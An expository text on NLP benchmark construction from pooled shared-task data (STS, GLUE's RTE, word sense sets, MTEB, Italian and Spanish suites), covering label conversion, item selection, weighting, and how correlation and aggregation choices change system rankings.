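The mean gold score fell from 3.5 in 2012 to 3.0 in 2013, 2.8 in 2014, 2.4 in 2015 and 2016, and 2.3 in 2017. Details of the yearly sets support the view that selection and filtering caused the fall. In 2013, Agirre and colleagues reported that the scores for headlines and glosses were spread fairly evenly, which implies a mean near 2.5. Machine-translation pairs made up one-third of the set, and most scored between 3.5 and 5. If they averaged 4.25, the whole set would average about 3.1, close to the actual 3.0. In 2016 the organisers tried to select up to 42 pairs for each whole-number score, which would again give a mean of about 2.5.

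Raters may also have become stricter, but the available checks would not show it. In 2015 the organisers had Spanish raters rescore some pairs from 2014 and reported correlations of .92 and .886 with the old scores. These correlations would stay the same if every rater subtracted half a point. The organisers also changed the English instructions in 2016, dropping the advice to picture what a sentence describes.

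When a pool mixes years and sources, the differences between their averages matter as much as the overall drift. In the 2012 data, a system that returned random numbers would have a correlation near 0 on every source, but Agirre and colleagues reported that it would score .589 overall if its output on each source were first rescaled to fit the gold scores. Random output contains no information about the pairs, so the rescaling replaces it with the source's average gold score. The square of .589 is .35, so about 35% of the variation in the 2012 gold scores came from differences between the sources.

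The benchmark leaves out machine translation and glosses, so the figure for its own files is probably lower. But a model can still learn from the training part that pairs from some sources have lower scores. The only forum pairs in the training part, the DEFT forum posts, tend to have low scores. The forum pairs in the test part come from 2016, when the organisers balanced the scores, so a model that has learned to give forum text low scores would rate some of them too low and lose points.

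### What the organisers traded away in 2017

Keeping only three genres narrowed the benchmark's coverage. In the 2016 results, the best system scored .17 above the median system on question pairs and .21 above it on answer pairs, but only .05 to .06 above it on headlines, plagiarism and corrected translations. Large gaps make it easier to tell systems apart, so without the question pairs, the benchmark lacks one of that year's two most informative files.

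Collecting more ratings per pair makes the labels more reliable but leaves money for fewer pairs. If two raters' scores correlate at about .70, the highest correlation a system can be expected to reach with the average rating is .94 with three ratings per pair, .96 with five and .98 with ten. At five cents a rating, going from five to ten doubles the cost of each pair, so the same budget covers half as many. Five looks like a reasonable compromise, unless the researchers want to study disagreement between raters, which requires more. Filtering removes even more pairs. In 2015 the organisers kept 375 of the 2,000 pairs of forum answers that workers had rated.

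Licences also limit the choice of items. SemEval's *Semantic Textual Similarity for English*, a page describing the 2014 data, lists the image captions under a Creative Commons licence that allows anyone to share them. The organisers could not redistribute the museum and library records they used for a separate 2013 task, so they gave teams web addresses and a download script. That works for a contest lasting a few days, but a benchmark meant to last for years cannot depend on other people's web pages staying the same. Captions can be shared, but they are short and mostly describe visible scenes. The English captions of 2017 averaged 8.7 words a sentence, compared with 19.4 for the English sentences in that year's translation-quality data. A benchmark that favours open data will therefore tend to contain simpler language.

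The hardest trade-off is between difficult items and representative ones. Wang and colleagues found that the kinds of pairs models get wrong, such as those with abbreviations or reordered words, make up only a tiny part of existing test sets and hardly affect the results. A benchmark that reflects ordinary text will therefore give similar scores to a model that handles these pairs and one that does not. Selecting only difficult pairs solves this, but someone has to decide what counts as difficult. Wang and colleagues kept pairs on which a trained model was unsure and disagreed with a second model, so their set is hard for models like those two. They also found that more than half of the errors on existing sets were on pairs where people disagreed. A low success rate may mean either that the pairs require understanding or that they have no clear answer.

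### Item response theory

Item response theory offers a way to tell these cases apart. It is a statistical model from educational testing that estimates how hard each item is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. In the most common version, the probability that a system with ability *θ* answers item *i* correctly is

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a system has an even chance of success. The discrimination *a* determines how quickly the chance rises around that point. To estimate these values, researchers run many systems on all the items, record each success and failure, and use a program to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the results most probable. They usually fix the scale so that the abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

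STS systems output graded scores rather than right or wrong answers, but researchers can count an output as correct if it is close enough to the gold score. Cer and colleagues published the scores of the five leading systems on six difficult English pairs from 2017. In the table, a system is counted as correct on a pair if its score was within 1 point of the gold score.

| Pair | Gold score | Correct systems |
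|---|---|---|
| A cook preparing food / a cook making food | 5.0 | 3 of 5 |
| A man in a deserted field / a man outside in the field | 4.0 | 4 of 5 |
| A girl in water without goggles / with goggles | 3.0 | 1 of 5 |
| The man, the dog and the canoe | 1.8 | 0 of 5 |
| A young girl / a young boy with the woman | 1.0 | 1 of 5 |
| Children watching a movie / picture day for the boys | 0.2 | 2 of 5 |

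Six items and five systems are far too few to fit the model, but they illustrate the patterns it would detect. Only DT_Team and FCICU got the movie pair right, and they also had the most correct answers overall, three each, as expected for an item with high discrimination. The cook pair seems to discriminate less well, because ITNLP-AiKF got it right and nothing else, while FCICU got it wrong. No system got the canoe pair right, so it was hard for these five, but the results don't show whether it separates better systems from worse ones.

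Invented values make the effect of discrimination easier to see. Take an item with *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 2. A system of average ability, *θ* = 0, has a 27% chance of getting it right, and one at *θ* = 1 has a 73% chance. With the same difficulty and *a* = 0.5, the chances are 44% and 56%, so the item hardly distinguishes the two systems. The information an item provides about a system's ability is

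$$I_i(\theta) = a_i^2\, P_i(\theta)\,\bigl(1 - P_i(\theta)\bigr)$$

At *θ* = 0.5, the first item's information is 1 and the second's is 0.0625, so sixteen items of the second kind provide as much information as one of the first. Information adds up across separate items, so researchers simply choose the items with the most information at the abilities they want to compare.

The same formula shows that such a selection becomes less useful as systems improve. For a system at *θ* = 3, the first item provides only about 0.027, because the system almost always gets it right. Items chosen to separate the systems of 2017 would therefore do little to separate much stronger ones. The model also assumes a single ability, whereas STS systems ranked differently on different sources, so items that test a rarer skill may look like poor discriminators. Dropping items with low discrimination can remove wrong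 gold scores, but it will also remove sentences that people read in different ways.

Some recent benchmark builders use simpler statistics to similar ends. Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025), in *FIN-bench-v2*, assembled Finnish tests for language models from existing benchmarks and kept or dropped whole tasks instead of single items. They trained five small models of 2.15 billion parameters each, four on different Finnish collections and one on English as a control, and measured them repeatedly during training. They kept a task if scores rose steadily with training, stood out clearly from random variation, beat guessing, and ranked the models in a consistent order. (They describe tasks at the level of guessing as unsuitable, but the rule as printed requires a value of at least 0 on a measure that cannot go below 0, so it excludes nothing.)

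The Finnish versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, failed the criteria. Both may have been too hard for models of that size, and might still separate larger ones. The selection also has the same problem as the overlap filters in STS. Of the five models, the one trained on text machine-translated from English consistently beat those trained on Finnish text by human authors. Kytöniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because most of the tasks are also translations and share the stylistic quirks of that model's training text. A task that steadily favored translated text would also have met one of the criteria for keeping it, that it rank the models consistently.

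## Other benchmarks built from shared tasks

All the yearly English STS sets used the same scale, so the organisers of the STS Benchmark could copy the human scores unchanged. They also published the human scores for the test set. Researchers who pooled other shared tasks often found that the labels had changed from one contest to the next, and had to convert them. Some withheld the test labels. Others kept the data sets separate and combined only the scores, producing a suite (a group of separate tests) instead of one data set.

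### Textual entailment in GLUE

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a suite of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built from existing data sets, including the STS Benchmark. Another of the nine, RTE, pools data from the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, yearly contests in judging whether a text entails a hypothesis.

Wang, Singh and colleagues combined the first, second, third and fifth challenges. They left out the fourth because it was not publicly available, and the sixth and seventh because they did not fit the standard form of the task. The combined set, drawn from news and Wikipedia, has about 2,500 training pairs, fewer than 300 development pairs and 3,000 test pairs. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a paper on one type of neural network, incorrectly describes the set as covering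 "RTE1–RTE5", which would include the fourth.

Some of the challenges had two labels and others had three: entailment, contradiction (the hypothesis conflicts with the text) and neutral (neither). To make them match, Wang, Singh and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral into "not entailment". This required no new annotation, whereas splitting the two-label data into three would have required people to reread the pairs.

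Merging neutral and contradiction into one label hides any confusion between them. Suppose a test has 50 entailments, 35 neutral pairs and 15 contradictions, and a system labels every entailment and neutral pair correctly but labels every contradiction neutral. It scores 85% with three labels and 100% with two. This version of RTE therefore cannot test the distinction a program needs to find conflicting news reports. The same conversion has reached other languages. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), which presents a Turkish counterpart of GLUE, describes the same four challenges and the same two labels.

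GLUE also handles test labels differently from the STS Benchmark. Researchers upload their systems' output to a website for scoring, as in a SemEval contest. The RTE test file has no labels, according to the documentation of Flair, a programming library for language processing, which makes it harder to tune a system on the test set. But Wang, Singh and colleagues write that only four of the nine tasks have privately held test data, and RTE is not one of them, so someone could probably recover its labels from the original challenge data.

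Conversion can also introduce faults. For QNLI, another GLUE task, Wang, Singh and colleagues took a data set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, paired each question with individual sentences, and asked whether the sentence contained the answer. They had to replace their first release because a flaw let systems solve an easier task instead. They also warn that a model's score on the converted task has no systematic relation to its score on the original.

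### One list of word senses for five contests

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing the meaning of a word in its context from a fixed list, usually WordNet, a large database of English words and their senses. WordNet has gone through several versions, so systems tested on different contests were choosing from different lists. Researchers had also trained them on different data.

In *Word Sense Disambiguation*, Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli (2017) converted five datasets from Senseval and SemEval to WordNet 3.0. The baseline in the last column below always picks the sense that WordNet lists first. The baseline's scores come from NLP-progress' *Word Sense Disambiguation*, a web page that collects published results.

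| Contest | Items | Original WordNet version | Average number of candidate senses | First-sense baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 (2001) | 2,282 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 66.8 |
| Senseval-3 (2004) | 1,850 | 1.7.1 | 6.8 | 66.2 |
| SemEval 2007 | 455 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 55.2 |
| SemEval 2013 | 1,644 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 63.0 |
| SemEval 2015 | 1,022 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 67.8 |
| All five | 7,253 | | | 65.2 |

Raganato and colleagues first rewrote the files in one format. They then replaced the old senses using an existing automatic mapping between WordNet versions, but accepted only mappings with 100% confidence. They checked the remaining labels by hand, fewer than 10% of the items in any converted set, and relabelled or deleted items where necessary. They also deleted the labels of auxiliary verbs, following the rules of the more recent contests. Finally, they ran one program over all the texts to identify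 each word's part of speech and dictionary form, so that every system would start from the same information.

They converted a separate corpus, SemCor, for training instead of dividing the contest data into training and test parts as the STS organisers did. SemCor has about 226,000 words labelled by hand. They trained all the learning systems they compared on it, with or without a second, automatically labelled corpus. Researchers usually report a score for each contest and one for the whole pool.

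The pooled labels contained many errors. Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022), in *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, had an expert linguist check 5,523 items, leaving out words with only one sense and the 2007 set, which researchers often use for development. The linguist accepted 72.6% of the labels unchanged. Another 9.4% needed an additional sense, 8.0% had a wrong sense, and for 6.8% WordNet had no suitable sense. In the remaining 3.2%, the problem was the word's boundaries, dictionary form or part of speech.

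In one item, "ties" in "close ties with the Iraqi Oil Ministry" was labeled with the sense of a contest that ends with equal scores. This item comes from the 2013 shared task, which used WordNet 3.0 from the start, so conversion between WordNet versions cannot have caused the error. Maru and colleagues did not separate the original annotators' mistakes from those caused by conversion.

Their corrected set has 4,917 items. The best of the seven systems they tested improved from 78.3 to 81.6 on those items, and the ranking of the seven did not change. At that level, a system's own mistakes still far outnumbered the wrong labels.

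In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) ran eight variants of the language model GPT-5.5 on the corrected set and flagged the 363 items where at least six disagreed with the label. Three lexicographers then independently chose a sense for each flagged item without knowing the existing label. If two of them agreed on a sense, it became the new label. This changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, leaving 4,861. The best model now scores 95.6%, so it gets about 214 items wrong, almost the same as the number of labels changed. Errors in the old labels could easily have decided the order of the best models.

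Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that the way they chose items to review favours language models. The lexicographers could change a label only where models had disputed it, and nobody rechecked the other 4,554 items. A random sample would have given a fairer estimate of the remaining errors, but the lexicographers would have spent most of their time on items with correct labels.

Philippov and colleagues also give a reason to accept some loss of detail. WordNet, for example, has one sense of "week" for any seven consecutive days and another for seven days starting on a Sunday. On the flagged items, the three lexicographers' agreement was only 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, both the lexicographers' agreement and the models' accuracy rose. Converting to coarser labels loses little if experts cannot apply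 the finer ones consistently. That defence seems weaker for RTE, because a text that contradicts a sentence is different from one that leaves its truth open.

### Suites for Spanish and Italian

ODESIA, a website at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, publishes results for language tasks in Spanish and English. One task is the English STS Benchmark, on which it ranks systems by Pearson correlation. Its page on the Spanish STS set of 2014, *Semantic textual similarity es-es*, describes pairs from Wikipedia and newswire scored from 0 to 4, with only 65 labelled pairs for training.

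Keeping these sets separate avoids having to convert scores from one scale to another. English scores go up to 5, but Spanish scores only go up to 4. Merging the sets would require multiplying the Spanish scores by 1.25 and assuming that the results are equivalent to the English scores. If researchers compute the correlation for each set separately, the difference in scale does not matter.

The Italian suites draw on EVALITA, a series of contests run by the Italian Association for Computational Linguistics. Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025) write in *Evalita-LLM* that EVALITA has produced about 70 data sets in fifteen years, about 35 of them available under open licences. They started with about 15 candidates and kept ten tasks for large language models, eight of them from EVALITA. They dropped tasks that were too complex for the models they used during development, so the suite may leave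 out abilities that stronger models now have. All ten test sets are on Hugging Face with their answers.

Several of the tasks differ substantially from the original contests. In a 2016 task, systems received a customer's question to a water company and had to find the matching entry among 406 frequently asked questions. The best system scored 44.39 out of 100. Magnini and colleagues turned this into a multiple-choice test with four answers, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of about 0.25%. In their example, a customer asks what kind of contract an empty shop needs, and the wrong answers concern water pressure on high ground, the transfer of contracts and sewer connections. A model can rule these out by topic alone, whereas in the original task it also had to reject similar questions. The old and new scores are therefore not comparable, even though both tasks use the same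 text.

A 2020 shared task on hate speech had teams train their systems on tweets, then tested them separately on tweets and on news headlines, where the best scores were 80.88 and 77.44. When Magnini and colleagues converted the task into a benchmark, they combined the 1,263 tweets and 500 headlines into one test file, so a single score no longer shows whether a system does worse on headlines. The merger matters less for the models they had in mind, which have not been trained on the task's tweets, but people who use the suite still cannot see which kind of text caused the errors.

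*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) describes CALAMITA, a larger suite built by the Italian research community. It reuses several EVALITA sets, including the hate speech and sentiment sets that Magnini and colleagues chose. A model's scores on the two suites therefore come partly from the same tests.

### Yearly sets side by side in MTEB

MTEB, the collection of tests for embedding models mentioned earlier, scores almost every dataset separately. The Embeddings Benchmark catalogue lists 48 STS tasks, all scored by the Spearman correlation between human ratings and the cosine similarities of a model's embeddings. The STS sets from 2012 to 2017 are six separate tasks, and the STS Benchmark is a seventh. An exception is STSES, which merges the Spanish test sets of 2014 and 2015.

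This design keeps the differences between years visible and lets the maintainers add new material without changing the old tests, as they did with a 2022 SemEval contest on the similarity of news articles. But many of the tasks overlap. Counting translations and subsets, 17 of the 48 come from the STS contests of 2012 to 2017, and nine of those are versions of the STS Benchmark. The 254 pairs of forum answers from 2016 make up 18% of the STS Benchmark's test set and 21% of the 2016 set, so they affect two scores that look independent.

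The catalogue also wrongly describes the 2016 STS set as "SemEval-2016 Task 4" and cites a paper on the sentiment of tweets for it. The STS contest that year was Task 1.

*MTEB-BR* (Stekel, 2026) applies the same approach to Brazilian Portuguese but excludes all translated data. Its 22 tasks come from 17 text collections, four of which are used in more than one task. One of the four is ASSIN, a Portuguese shared task whose sentence pairs have both similarity scores and entailment labels, and MTEB-BR uses it once for each. The table compares MTEB-BR with the other designs.

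| Benchmark | What it combines | Conversion | Test labels | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS Benchmark | 8,628 pairs from six contests | None | Public | One data set |
| RTE in GLUE | About 5,800 pairs from four challenges | Three labels to two | Withheld, but not secret | One data set within a suite |
| Word sense framework | 7,253 items from five contests | Older WordNet versions to 3.0 | Public | One data set, also scored by contest |
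| ODESIA | Spanish and English tasks, including two STS sets | None for the STS sets | Public for the STS Benchmark | Suite |
| Evalita-LLM | Ten Italian tasks, eight from EVALITA | Some tasks recast, such as search as multiple choice | Public | Suite |
| MTEB | 48 STS tasks, among other types | None for the English yearly sets | Public | Suite |
| MTEB-BR | 22 tasks from 17 collections | Some collections recast for several tasks | Public | Suite |

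### What an average over related tasks measures

Pooled data sets weight items equally, while most suites weight tasks equally. This choice can change a ranking, as it does in the word sense results. On the whole pool, the Babelfy system scores 65.5 and the first-sense baseline 65.2. If the five contests count equally, the baseline averages 63.80 and Babelfy 63.76. The small 2007 set, where Babelfy does worse than the baseline, makes up 6% of the items but 20% of the equal-weight average. Both methods are valid and the gap is tiny either way, but a report that gives only the ranking depends on a choice of weighting that readers may not notice.

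GLUE ranks systems by the mean of their nine task scores. Its smallest test, WNLI, has 146 items, so one item there affects the overall score about as much as 20 items in RTE. Four of the nine tasks, including RTE, are framed as entailment, so entailment accounts for 44% of the score. The STS Benchmark also takes 1,500 of its pairs from the Microsoft news paraphrases used in MRPC, another GLUE task.

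Splitting one source into several tasks increases its weight in the same way. One group of abilities in CALAMITA has 42 subtasks, and 18 of them come from three sources, partly because the same material appears with different instructions or question formats. If every subtask counted equally, those three sources would have 43% of the weight in the group's average.

To test how much such overlap matters, Stekel embedded 100 texts from each MTEB-BR task, averaged each task's embeddings and compared the averages. After correcting for what all the tasks had in common, Stekel found that most pairs of tasks were nearly unrelated. The two ASSIN tasks had a similarity of 1.00, as expected, because they use the same sentences.

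The second check compared how the tasks rank 93 models. The Spearman correlation between two tasks' rankings averaged 0.53 and ranged from −0.16 to 0.97. The two most correlated tasks were both built from Quati, a collection of search queries. In one, a model searches 50,000 documents, and in the other it reorders a smaller set of candidates for the same queries. The first check had not identified this pair, so comparing texts alone can miss tasks that measure almost the same thing. Quati has only 50 queries, but they determine two of the 22 scores, or 9% of the average.

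Finally, Stekel removed four tasks that reused material (two reranking tasks, one clustering task and one of the ASSIN tasks) and ranked the models again. To compare the two rankings, Stekel used Kendall's correlation, which is the number of pairs of models in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The result was 0.97, so about 64 of the 4,278 pairs among the 93 models changed order. Seven of the top ten models kept their places.

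The overlap makes little difference to the list as a whole, but it matters more near the top, where the scores are close. In the full suite, voyage-context-4 is fourth, 0.0002 ahead of Octen-Embedding-8B. Recalculating the scores from Stekel's results for each task, without the four redundant tasks, puts it at least 0.006 behind Octen-Embedding-8B, whichever ASSIN task is kept. Its gap to the leader also grows from 0.014 to about 0.025. The redundant tasks happened to suit this model, although Stekel's analysis finds that the top six models are too close to separate.

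Equal weights also do not give tasks equal influence. The standard deviation of the 93 models' scores is 0.197 on a medical search task but only 0.034 on a task about emotions in text. The search task therefore affects the models' order far more, although each task counts for one twenty-second of the average. Weighting the seven task types equally instead produces a ranking whose Kendall correlation with the original is 0.91, so about 190 pairs of models change order.

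Removing tasks that reuse the same text also leaves some of the imbalance. Six of the 22 tasks use legal or regulatory Portuguese. Three of them come from one collection of court decisions, and Stekel's test removed two of those three. The four remaining legal and regulatory tasks make up 22% of the shorter suite, so a model that is good at legal text still has an advantage over one that is better at conversation, which the suite does not test.

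## When scores from different papers can be compared

In MTEB one program scores every model, so readers can compare the results directly. Cer and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale when they introduced the STS Benchmark. They took published sentence-embedding methods, ran most of them on the new data, and reported the results in one table with systems from the 2017 contest.

The change of data affected some systems more than others, as it had in the yearly contests. On the 250 English pairs of the 2017 contest, the best run from SEF@UHH, a University of Hamburg team, scored 78.8, and the best run from RTM, Biçici's system, scored 64.1. On the benchmark's test set, SEF@UHH scored 59.2 and RTM scored 70.6. RTM learns from human scores, so the change of training data may explain part of its gain. SEF@UHH's method doesn't use human scores, so its drop of almost 20 points most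 likely comes from the different sentences.

### Contest systems and published methods in one table

The table below gives ten of the results as Pearson correlations multiplied by 100. The first three rows are contest systems.

| System or method | How it works | Development | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECNU | Averages the scores of seven models, four of them neural | 84.7 | 81.0 | −3.7 |
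| BIT | Combines word rarity with summed word embeddings | 82.9 | 80.9 | −2.0 |
| HCTI | Neural network trained on STS pairs | 83.4 | 78.4 | −5.0 |
| InferSent | Neural network trained on SNLI's entailment labels | 80.1 | 75.8 | −4.3 |
| Sent2Vec | Sums embeddings of words and word pairs | 78.7 | 75.5 | −3.2 |
| SIF | Weights rare words more and removes directions that sentences share | 80.1 | 72.0 | −8.1 |
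| PV-DBOW | Learns an embedding for a whole passage | 72.2 | 64.9 | −7.3 |
| Word2vec | Averages word embeddings | 70.0 | 56.5 | −13.5 |
| LexVec | Averages word embeddings | 68.9 | 55.8 | −13.1 |
| GloVe | Averages word embeddings | 52.4 | 40.6 | −11.8 |

Because every row uses the same sentences, some conclusions are fairly safe. The best contest system scored about 5 points higher than the best published embedding method. Among the simple averages, the choice of word embeddings alone changed the score by up to 16 points. The rows still differ in other ways, since ECNU and HCTI learned from human similarity scores and the averaged embeddings did not.

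The organisers also made choices that affect the scores. A word missing from a set of embeddings contributes nothing to the average, so they tried to split the sentences into words and spell them as the makers of each set had. For LexVec this meant writing numbers as words and removing punctuation. They found no public description of the procedure for Word2vec, so they used their own rules, such as replacing every number of more than one digit with a single "#". Another group that skipped this step could get a different score from the same vectors.

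PV-DBOW shows how much such details can matter. The organisers ran a PV-DBOW model that other researchers had trained on newswire, and it scored about 65 on the STS Benchmark. SEF@UHH also compared PV-DBOW embeddings by cosine, but scored 59.2, almost 6 points less. The score of 65 therefore describes one trained model rather than PV-DBOW in general.

### Why the test scores were lower

Most methods scored lower on the test part than on the development part, and some much lower. The test items may be harder, or the researchers may have tuned their methods to the development part. When someone tries several settings and keeps the best one, its score on the 1,500 development pairs tends to be partly luck, which doesn't carry over to the test part.

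Cer and colleagues did some tuning of this kind. When a method had several sets of published vectors, they reported results for the set with the best development score. For SIF they also varied the weighting, the number of directions to remove and the word embeddings.

But more tuning did not always go with a larger fall in score. Word2vec, which had almost nothing to tune, fell by 13.5 points, while SIF fell by 8.1. The final version of SIF used LexVec embeddings, so it can be compared with the plain LexVec average, although the organisers used a slightly different version of the vectors for that average. SIF beat the average by 11.2 points on the development part and by 16.2 on the test part. This advantage should have shrunk if SIF's settings had mainly been lucky.

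The items are therefore the better explanation. The two parts draw equally on every news and caption file, so these pairs should be about equally hard apart from chance. Only the forum pairs come from different sources in the two parts, and averaged embeddings may do especially badly on the 2016 answers in the test part. Long sentences contain many common words, which make their averages similar, so two unrelated long answers can have a high cosine. SIF reduces this effect, which would fit its smaller fall in score. Computing a separate correlation for each file would test this.

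*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021), a later paper, involved far more tuning. Its method trains a language model to produce better sentence embeddings. Each sentence passes through the model twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and the model learns to make the two embeddings similar to each other and different from those of other sentences. Gao, Yao and Chen tried four batch sizes (the number of sentences the model processes at a time) and three learning rates. During training, they measured the model on the benchmark's development part every 250 steps and kept the best version. With a million training sentences, trying every combination requires about 345 measurements on the same 1,500 pairs.

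This model scored 82.5 on the development part and 76.9 on the test part. A second version, also trained on entailment data, scored 86.2 and 84.3. Gao and colleagues selected both in a similar way, so tuning alone cannot explain why the first version's score fell almost three times as much as the second's. They call the first version "unsupervised" because it learns from plain sentences without labels, but they used human scores to select it.

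Development and test scores are not interchangeable. SIF and InferSent tied at 80.1 on the development part, but InferSent was 3.8 points ahead on the test part. Comparing SIF's development score with InferSent's test score of 75.8 would wrongly put SIF ahead.

### Pearson, Spearman and the extra regressor

Papers that all used the test part still published incompatible scores. For the same 1,379 pairs, Gao and colleagues list 58.0 for averaged GloVe embeddings and 68.0 for InferSent, both copied from a 2019 paper on the embedding model Sentence-BERT (SBERT). Cer and colleagues had reported 40.6 and 75.8. InferSent therefore leads GloVe by 35 points in Cer and colleagues' results but by only 10 in Gao and colleagues' table.

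Gao and colleagues traced such discrepancies to three choices: whether to report Pearson or Spearman correlation, whether to train an extra model on top of the embeddings, and how to combine the results from several sources. Among ten papers from 2016 to 2021, including their own, they found six different combinations of these choices.

| Extra model on top | Correlation | How the sources are combined | Papers |
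|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pearson | Simple average | 2 |
| No | Pearson | Simple average | 1 |
| No | Spearman | Simple average | 1 |
| No | Spearman | Average weighted by size | 2 |
| No | Spearman | Concatenated | 3 |
| No | Both | Concatenated | 1 |

Few papers stated how they had combined the sources, so Gao and colleagues had to work out some entries from the published code or by reproducing the results.

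The choice of correlation matters most for methods whose scores bunch together. Averaged word embeddings often give cosines close to 1 for all but the most different pairs. Suppose five pairs have human scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a method gives them cosines of 0.30, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97. The Spearman correlation is 1 because both sets of scores rank the pairs in the same order. The Pearson correlation is 0.85 because the cosines rise steeply at first and then hardly at all. The choice of correlation may explain part of GloVe's 17-point gain between the two tables. Different vectors or text processing could explain the rest.

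The contest organisers preferred Pearson because it accounts for the distances between scores. Gao and colleagues prefer Spearman, following the argument that only the ranking matters for sentence embeddings, since nobody expects a cosine of 0.8 to mean exactly 4 out of 5. Six of the seven papers in their list from 2019 or later used Spearman.

When systems score closely, the choice of correlation measure can change the winner. The Qatar Computing Research Institute published results from a 2014 contest on semantic relatedness, ranking systems by Pearson correlation. ECNU comes first with .828, just ahead of Stanford's system, and The Meaning Factory is third with .827. In a second column, which appears to be Spearman correlation, The Meaning Factory has .772 and ECNU has .769, so The Meaning Factory would have won on that measure.

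The extra model is usually a linear regressor, a formula that learns how much weight to give each feature of a sentence pair. SentEval, a widely used toolkit for testing sentence embeddings, trains one by default for the STS Benchmark. It leaves the embeddings as they are and learns from the human scores in the training part. If **f** is a list of features computed from the two embeddings, such as the differences between them at each position, the predicted score is

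$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{f} + b$$

where the regressor learns the weights **w** and the constant *b*.

A regressor can ignore parts of an embedding that have nothing to do with meaning. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for the topic of a sentence and one for its style. Two sentences with the same topic and opposite styles might have the embeddings (2, 3) and (2, −3). Their cosine is −5/13, or −0.38, which rates them as dissimilar. With enough training pairs, a regressor can learn to give style no weight and rate the two sentences as similar.

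A score obtained with a regressor indicates how much information about similarity the embeddings contain, while a score from plain cosines indicates how well the cosines alone measure similarity, which is closer to how a search engine would use the embeddings. InferSent's 68.0 came from plain cosines. Its 75.8 probably came from a regressor, since its developers used one in their own paper and the organisers took the score from a developer instead of computing it themselves. If so, both scores are correct for the same embeddings.

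### Concatenated and averaged scores

Each yearly set contains several sources. Researchers can compute a correlation for each source and average the results, or compute a single correlation over all the pairs. Gao and colleagues found that this choice can reverse a comparison.

Their example is BERT-whitening, a method for improving the embeddings of BERT, an early pretrained language model. BERT's embeddings tend to point in similar directions, so most cosines are high. Whitening corrects this with the formula

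$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}} = (\mathbf{v} - \boldsymbol{\mu})\,W$$

It subtracts the average embedding **μ** and multiplies by a matrix *W*, chosen so that all positions vary equally and independently. One version of the method estimates **μ** and *W* from sentences in natural language inference (NLI) data, also called textual entailment data. The other, the "target" version, estimates them from the sentences of the test set, without their human scores.

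The table gives average Spearman correlations over seven sets: the yearly sets from 2012 to 2016, the STS Benchmark, and SICK, a relatedness set. It also includes results for flow, a method with the same purpose as whitening, and SBERT, a version of BERT trained to produce sentence embeddings.

| Method | Averaged, NLI | Averaged, target | Concatenated, NLI | Concatenated, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
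| BERT-whitening | 67.59 | 69.19 | 66.28 | 64.26 |
| BERT-flow | 65.38 | 69.57 | 66.55 | 66.31 |
| SBERT-whitening | 76.80 | 76.56 | 77.00 | 72.64 |
| SBERT-flow | 76.48 | 77.42 | 76.60 | 75.48 |

In three of the four rows, the target version scores higher when scores are averaged and lower when the pairs are concatenated. In the other row, it scores lower both ways, but by far more when the pairs are concatenated. The averaged figures in the last three rows come from the papers that introduced the methods, and Gao and colleagues computed all the other figures.

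The STS Benchmark and SICK each have a single correlation under both methods, so the whole difference comes from the five yearly sets. On these, the target version of BERT-whitening leads 70.5 to 68.2 with averaging but trails 63.6 to 66.4 with concatenation. Its score changes most on the 2012 set, from 63.4 with averaging to 42.9 with concatenation.

For example, suppose set A has three pairs with human scores of 1, 2 and 3, and a model gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Set B has three pairs with human scores of 3, 4 and 5, and the model gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Within each set, the model's scores rise linearly with the human scores, so both Pearson correlations are 1 and their average is 1. But the model rates every pair in set A above every pair in set B, while people rated every pair in set B at least as high as every pair in set A. Over all six pairs, the Pearson correlation is −0.48.

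The top of the Pearson formula can be split into two parts, one for differences within each set *k* and one for differences between the set averages:

$$\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y}) = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (x_i - \bar{x}_k)(y_i - \bar{y}_k) + \sum_k n_k (\bar{x}_k - \bar{x})(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of pairs in set *k*. In the example, the part within the sets is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The human averages are 2 and 4 and the model's averages are 0.8 and 0.4, so the part between the sets is 3 × (−1) × 0.2 + 3 × 1 × (−0.2) = −1.2. The total is −0.8. Dividing it by the denominator, √(10 × 0.28) = 1.67, gives −0.48. Spearman correlation has the same problem and comes to −0.41.

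A second model gives set A the scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and set B the scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. It gets one pair out of order in each set, so both correlations are 0.5. But it correctly rates set B higher than set A, and its correlation over all six pairs is 0.83. The first model has the higher average correlation (1 against 0.5), and the second has the higher concatenated score (0.83 against −0.48). Subtracting 0.6 from the first model's scores for set A would raise its concatenated score to 1.

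The target versions probably have the same weakness as the first model. Fitting them to the test sentences improves the ranking within most sources, but doesn't ensure that a cosine of 0.5 means the same degree of similarity in news headlines as in machine translations. If so, results on the 2012 set would suffer most, because its sources have very different average scores.

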